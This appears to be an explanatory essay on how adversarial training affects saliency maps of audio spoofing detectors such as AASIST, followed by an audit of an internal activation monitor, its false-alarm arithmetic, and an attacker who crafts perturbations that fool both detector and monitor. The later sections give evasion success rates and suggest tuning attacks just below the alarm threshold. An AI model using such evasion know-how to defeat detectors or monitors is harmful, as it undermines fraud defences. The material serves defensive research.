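Image researchers noticed early on that adversarial training changes saliency maps. In *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (2017), the gradients of adversarially trained classifiers looked slightly easier to interpret than those of ordinary ones. The gradients of classifiers trained with a direct penalty on gradient size looked much easier still. The researchers judged this by eye and made no quantitative claim.

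In *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability*, Kim, Seo and Jeon (2019) distinguished how a map looks from how well it reflects the classifier. They warned that some methods produce sharp maps by partly reconstructing the image, regardless of the network's decision. They therefore scored the maps of classifiers trained against attacks of different strengths, using remove-and-retrain and the reverse test, which keeps only the highest-ranked pixels. They subtracted the result for randomly chosen pixels from each result.

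The scores mostly rose with the strength of the attacks used in training, so the improvement was more than cosmetic. But accuracy on unaltered images fell almost in step as the scores rose. *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* (2021) similarly found, using a related retraining test, that the gradients of robust models did considerably better than those of standard models. One objection to both studies is that a retrained model is not the model being explained.

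Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*, offer a mathematical reason why the saliency maps look cleaner. As with the linear detector earlier, the attacker gains ε × Σ|wᵢ|, so adversarial training penalises the sum of the absolute weights, which tends to push small weights to zero.

Suppose fakes differ from genuine clips by 1 in one input and by 0.5 in another. Weights of 0.8 and 0.4 separate the classes by 0.8 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 1, and so do weights of 1 and 0. Weight decay, which penalizes squared weights, favors the first pair because its squares sum to 0.8 instead of 1. An attacker who can change each input by up to ε can lower the score by 1.2ε with the first pair but only by ε with the second, so adversarial training favors the second. The saliency map then highlights one input instead of two.

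Both maps are exactly accurate for their own detectors. The hardened detector's map is clearer because that detector uses less of the recording. A map of a hardened detector therefore does not explain an ordinary detector's verdict, even if the two share an architecture. A newspaper that preferred the clearer map would also have to use the hardened detector for the verdict and accept its false alarms.

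Lunk and colleagues prove their result for networks with one hidden layer, as the amount of data and the number of neurons grow and the attacker's budget shrinks. The proof covers a close variant of standard adversarial training. Their experiments on larger image classifiers agree with it. Larger attack budgets during training gave sparser gradients, and even small budgets that barely affected accuracy had some effect. Limiting the total energy of the perturbation instead of the change to each pixel did not make the gradients sparser. These results concern the sparsity of the gradients, not their faithfulness.

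*Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) reports that adversarial training usually makes saliency maps sparser and steadier when the input changes, but can make them less stable under perturbations that preserve the prediction. Adding a small smoothing step inside the network improved both stability and human ratings. Kitłowski and colleagues exploited a similar instability in audio models, distorting the maps without changing the predicted labels.

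*Explanation-Guided Adversarial Training for Robust and Interpretable Models* (2026) adds an explanation target to the adversarial training loop. Earlier methods usually either matched explanations to regions that people had marked or kept them stable under attack. The paper points out that stability alone is not enough, because a stable map can still highlight a misleading region. For speech, the PartialSpoof labels could serve as the marked regions. But a detector that reacts to the joins around a replaced word would then have to learn to credit the whole word, and might lose a useful cue.

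No known audio study compares a spoofing detector's explanation maps before and after adversarial training, and the results on images may not apply to audio. *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (2025) notes that robust features match patterns people can perceive in images, but not in some other kinds of data, where adversarial training can make explanations less faithful. Speech may be one of these. An image classifier that stops using faint textures can still rely on the shapes of objects, which people recognise. It is unclear what a detector that stops using faint vocoder traces would rely on instead, or whether an editor could hear it.

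The experiment would not be difficult. Someone could train a detector such as AASIST with and without adversarial perturbations, compute the same maps for both versions and run the deletion tests described earlier. Each map would need to be compared with random deletion on the same detector, because an adversarially trained detector's score may fall less when noise replaces part of a clip. Without that comparison, a faithful map for that detector could look worse than it is.

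### An alarm inside the detector

A detector can retain evidence that a clip is spoofed even after an attack reverses its verdict. Gavin_Lee trained a probe on the activity of one AASIST layer for unaltered clips, then applied it to fakes that an attack had caused the detector to label "bona fide". The probe classified 86.5% of them as spoofed. On ASVspoof 5, however, the share fell from about 82% near the input to 9% in the final embedding.

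The audit therefore also tested a monitor, a check that raises an alarm when internal activity looks unusual. For each class, the monitor stores the average activity μ of a layer and a matrix Σ that records how the activity values vary together. The distance of a new clip's activity z from that average is

d² = (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)

This Mahalanobis distance is large when the values combine in a way that is rare in ordinary clips. Suppose two values each have an average of 0 and a variance of 1, and their correlation is 0.9. The points (1, 1) and (1, −1) have the same Euclidean distance from the average, but d² is about 1.05 for the first and 20 for the second, because the two values are rarely as far apart as 1 and −1.

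Gavin_Lee first checked that the attack did more than add noise. The attack reversed AASIST's classification of 91.9% of clips, while random noise of equal energy reversed it for 0.09%. The best monitor used the final embedding and had an AUROC of 0.987 when the harmless clips were untouched. AUROC is the probability that a random attacked clip gets a higher alarm score than a random harmless one, so 0.5 is chance.

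Using untouched clips as the harmless examples makes the test too easy, because a monitor could pass by reacting to any change. When the harmless clips had added noise, MP3 compression or resampling, the AUROC fell to 0.851. With its alarm threshold set on untouched audio, the monitor flagged 73% of these processed clips. When the threshold was reset to flag only 5% of harmless clips, the monitor caught 60.8% of attacks if the harmless clips were MP3s and 54.8% if they had noise of the same energy as the attack.

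SSL-AASIST's best monitor had an AUROC of 0.823 against untouched clips, which was lower than AASIST's, but its AUROC of 0.920 against processed clips was higher. A developer who tested only against untouched clips would therefore have picked the wrong detector to monitor. Monitors on the 24 transformer layers of SSL-AASIST's pretrained encoder were useless at the threshold set on untouched audio because they raised an alarm for every processed clip.

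Even these results are probably optimistic, because all the recordings were studio speech processed by software, with no telephone codecs, room acoustics or cheap microphones. The monitor is also poor at detecting ordinary mistakes. On unattacked ASVspoof 2019 clips, AASIST's own confidence separated errors from correct verdicts with an AUROC of 0.954, compared with 0.659 for the best internal monitor.

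### How many alarms are real

Alarms are also less useful when attacks are rare. Suppose a bank receives a million calls, 1,000 of which contain attacks. At the audit's best setting, the monitor would catch about 610 of the attacks, but it would also raise false alarms on 5% of the 999,000 harmless calls, or 49,950 calls. About 1.2% of the 50,560 alarms would be real.

| Per million calls | Alarm | No alarm |
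|---|---|---|
| Attacked | 610 | 390 |
| Harmless | 49,950 | 949,050 |

The bank could not treat every alarm as fraud, but it might use the alarm to trigger a cheap second check, such as calling the customer back, on about one call in 20. If the catch rate stayed the same, the false alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.06% for half of the alarms to be real. The audit does not report how many attacks the monitor would catch at that setting, but it would almost certainly catch fewer.

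A larger share of the monitor's alarms would be correct if attacks were more common among the recordings the newspaper checks. If 50 of 1,000 recordings contained an attack, the monitor would catch about 30 and raise about 48 false alarms, so 39% of its alarms would be correct.

### Why an evaded monitor can still help

Gavin_Lee also tested an attacker who knew about the monitor and searched for perturbations that both reversed AASIST's classification and kept its internal activity looking normal. The monitor's AUROC fell to 0.088, far below chance, which means it usually scored attacked clips as more normal than harmless ones. But the attack's success rate also fell, from 92.2% to 13.0%, because few perturbations meet both conditions.

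Gavin_Lee concludes that a monitor can be worth keeping if evading it severely limits attackers, even if it catches nobody. The principle is sound, and the DGAP experiment supports it, since an attacker who had to stay under DGAP's threshold did much less damage than one facing no defence. But the fall to 13.0% overstates the protection, because an attacker does not have to stay under the threshold.

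Out of 1,000 attacked calls, 922 attacks succeed without a monitor. With a monitor set to a 5% false alarm rate, an attacker who hides from it completely succeeds 130 times. An attacker who ignores it still reverses the verdict 922 times, and if the monitor catches 61% of these, about 360 get through. The attacker therefore does better by ignoring the monitor, which cuts the success rate from 92% to 36%. This calculation assumes that the monitor catches successful attacks as often as unsuccessful ones.

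An attacker could probably do better than either. An AUROC of 0.088 means the attack made its clips look more normal than most harmless ones, which is far more than it needed. To avoid an alarm at a 5% false alarm rate, a clip only has to look more normal than the most unusual 5% of harmless clips. A search that aimed just below that threshold would have more perturbations to choose from, and its success rate could be well above 13%. A useful test would vary how strongly the attack is optimized to evade the monitor, from not at all to completely, and report the highest rate of undetected successes at a fixed false alarm rate.

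The result comes from AASIST alone, because Gavin_Lee could not ask the same question about SSL-AASIST. Neither detector was adversarially trained, and it is unclear how the two defences would interact. Adversarial training might force an attacker to make larger changes, which would be easier to notice. It might also make the detector react less to any change, leaving a monitor less to detect.
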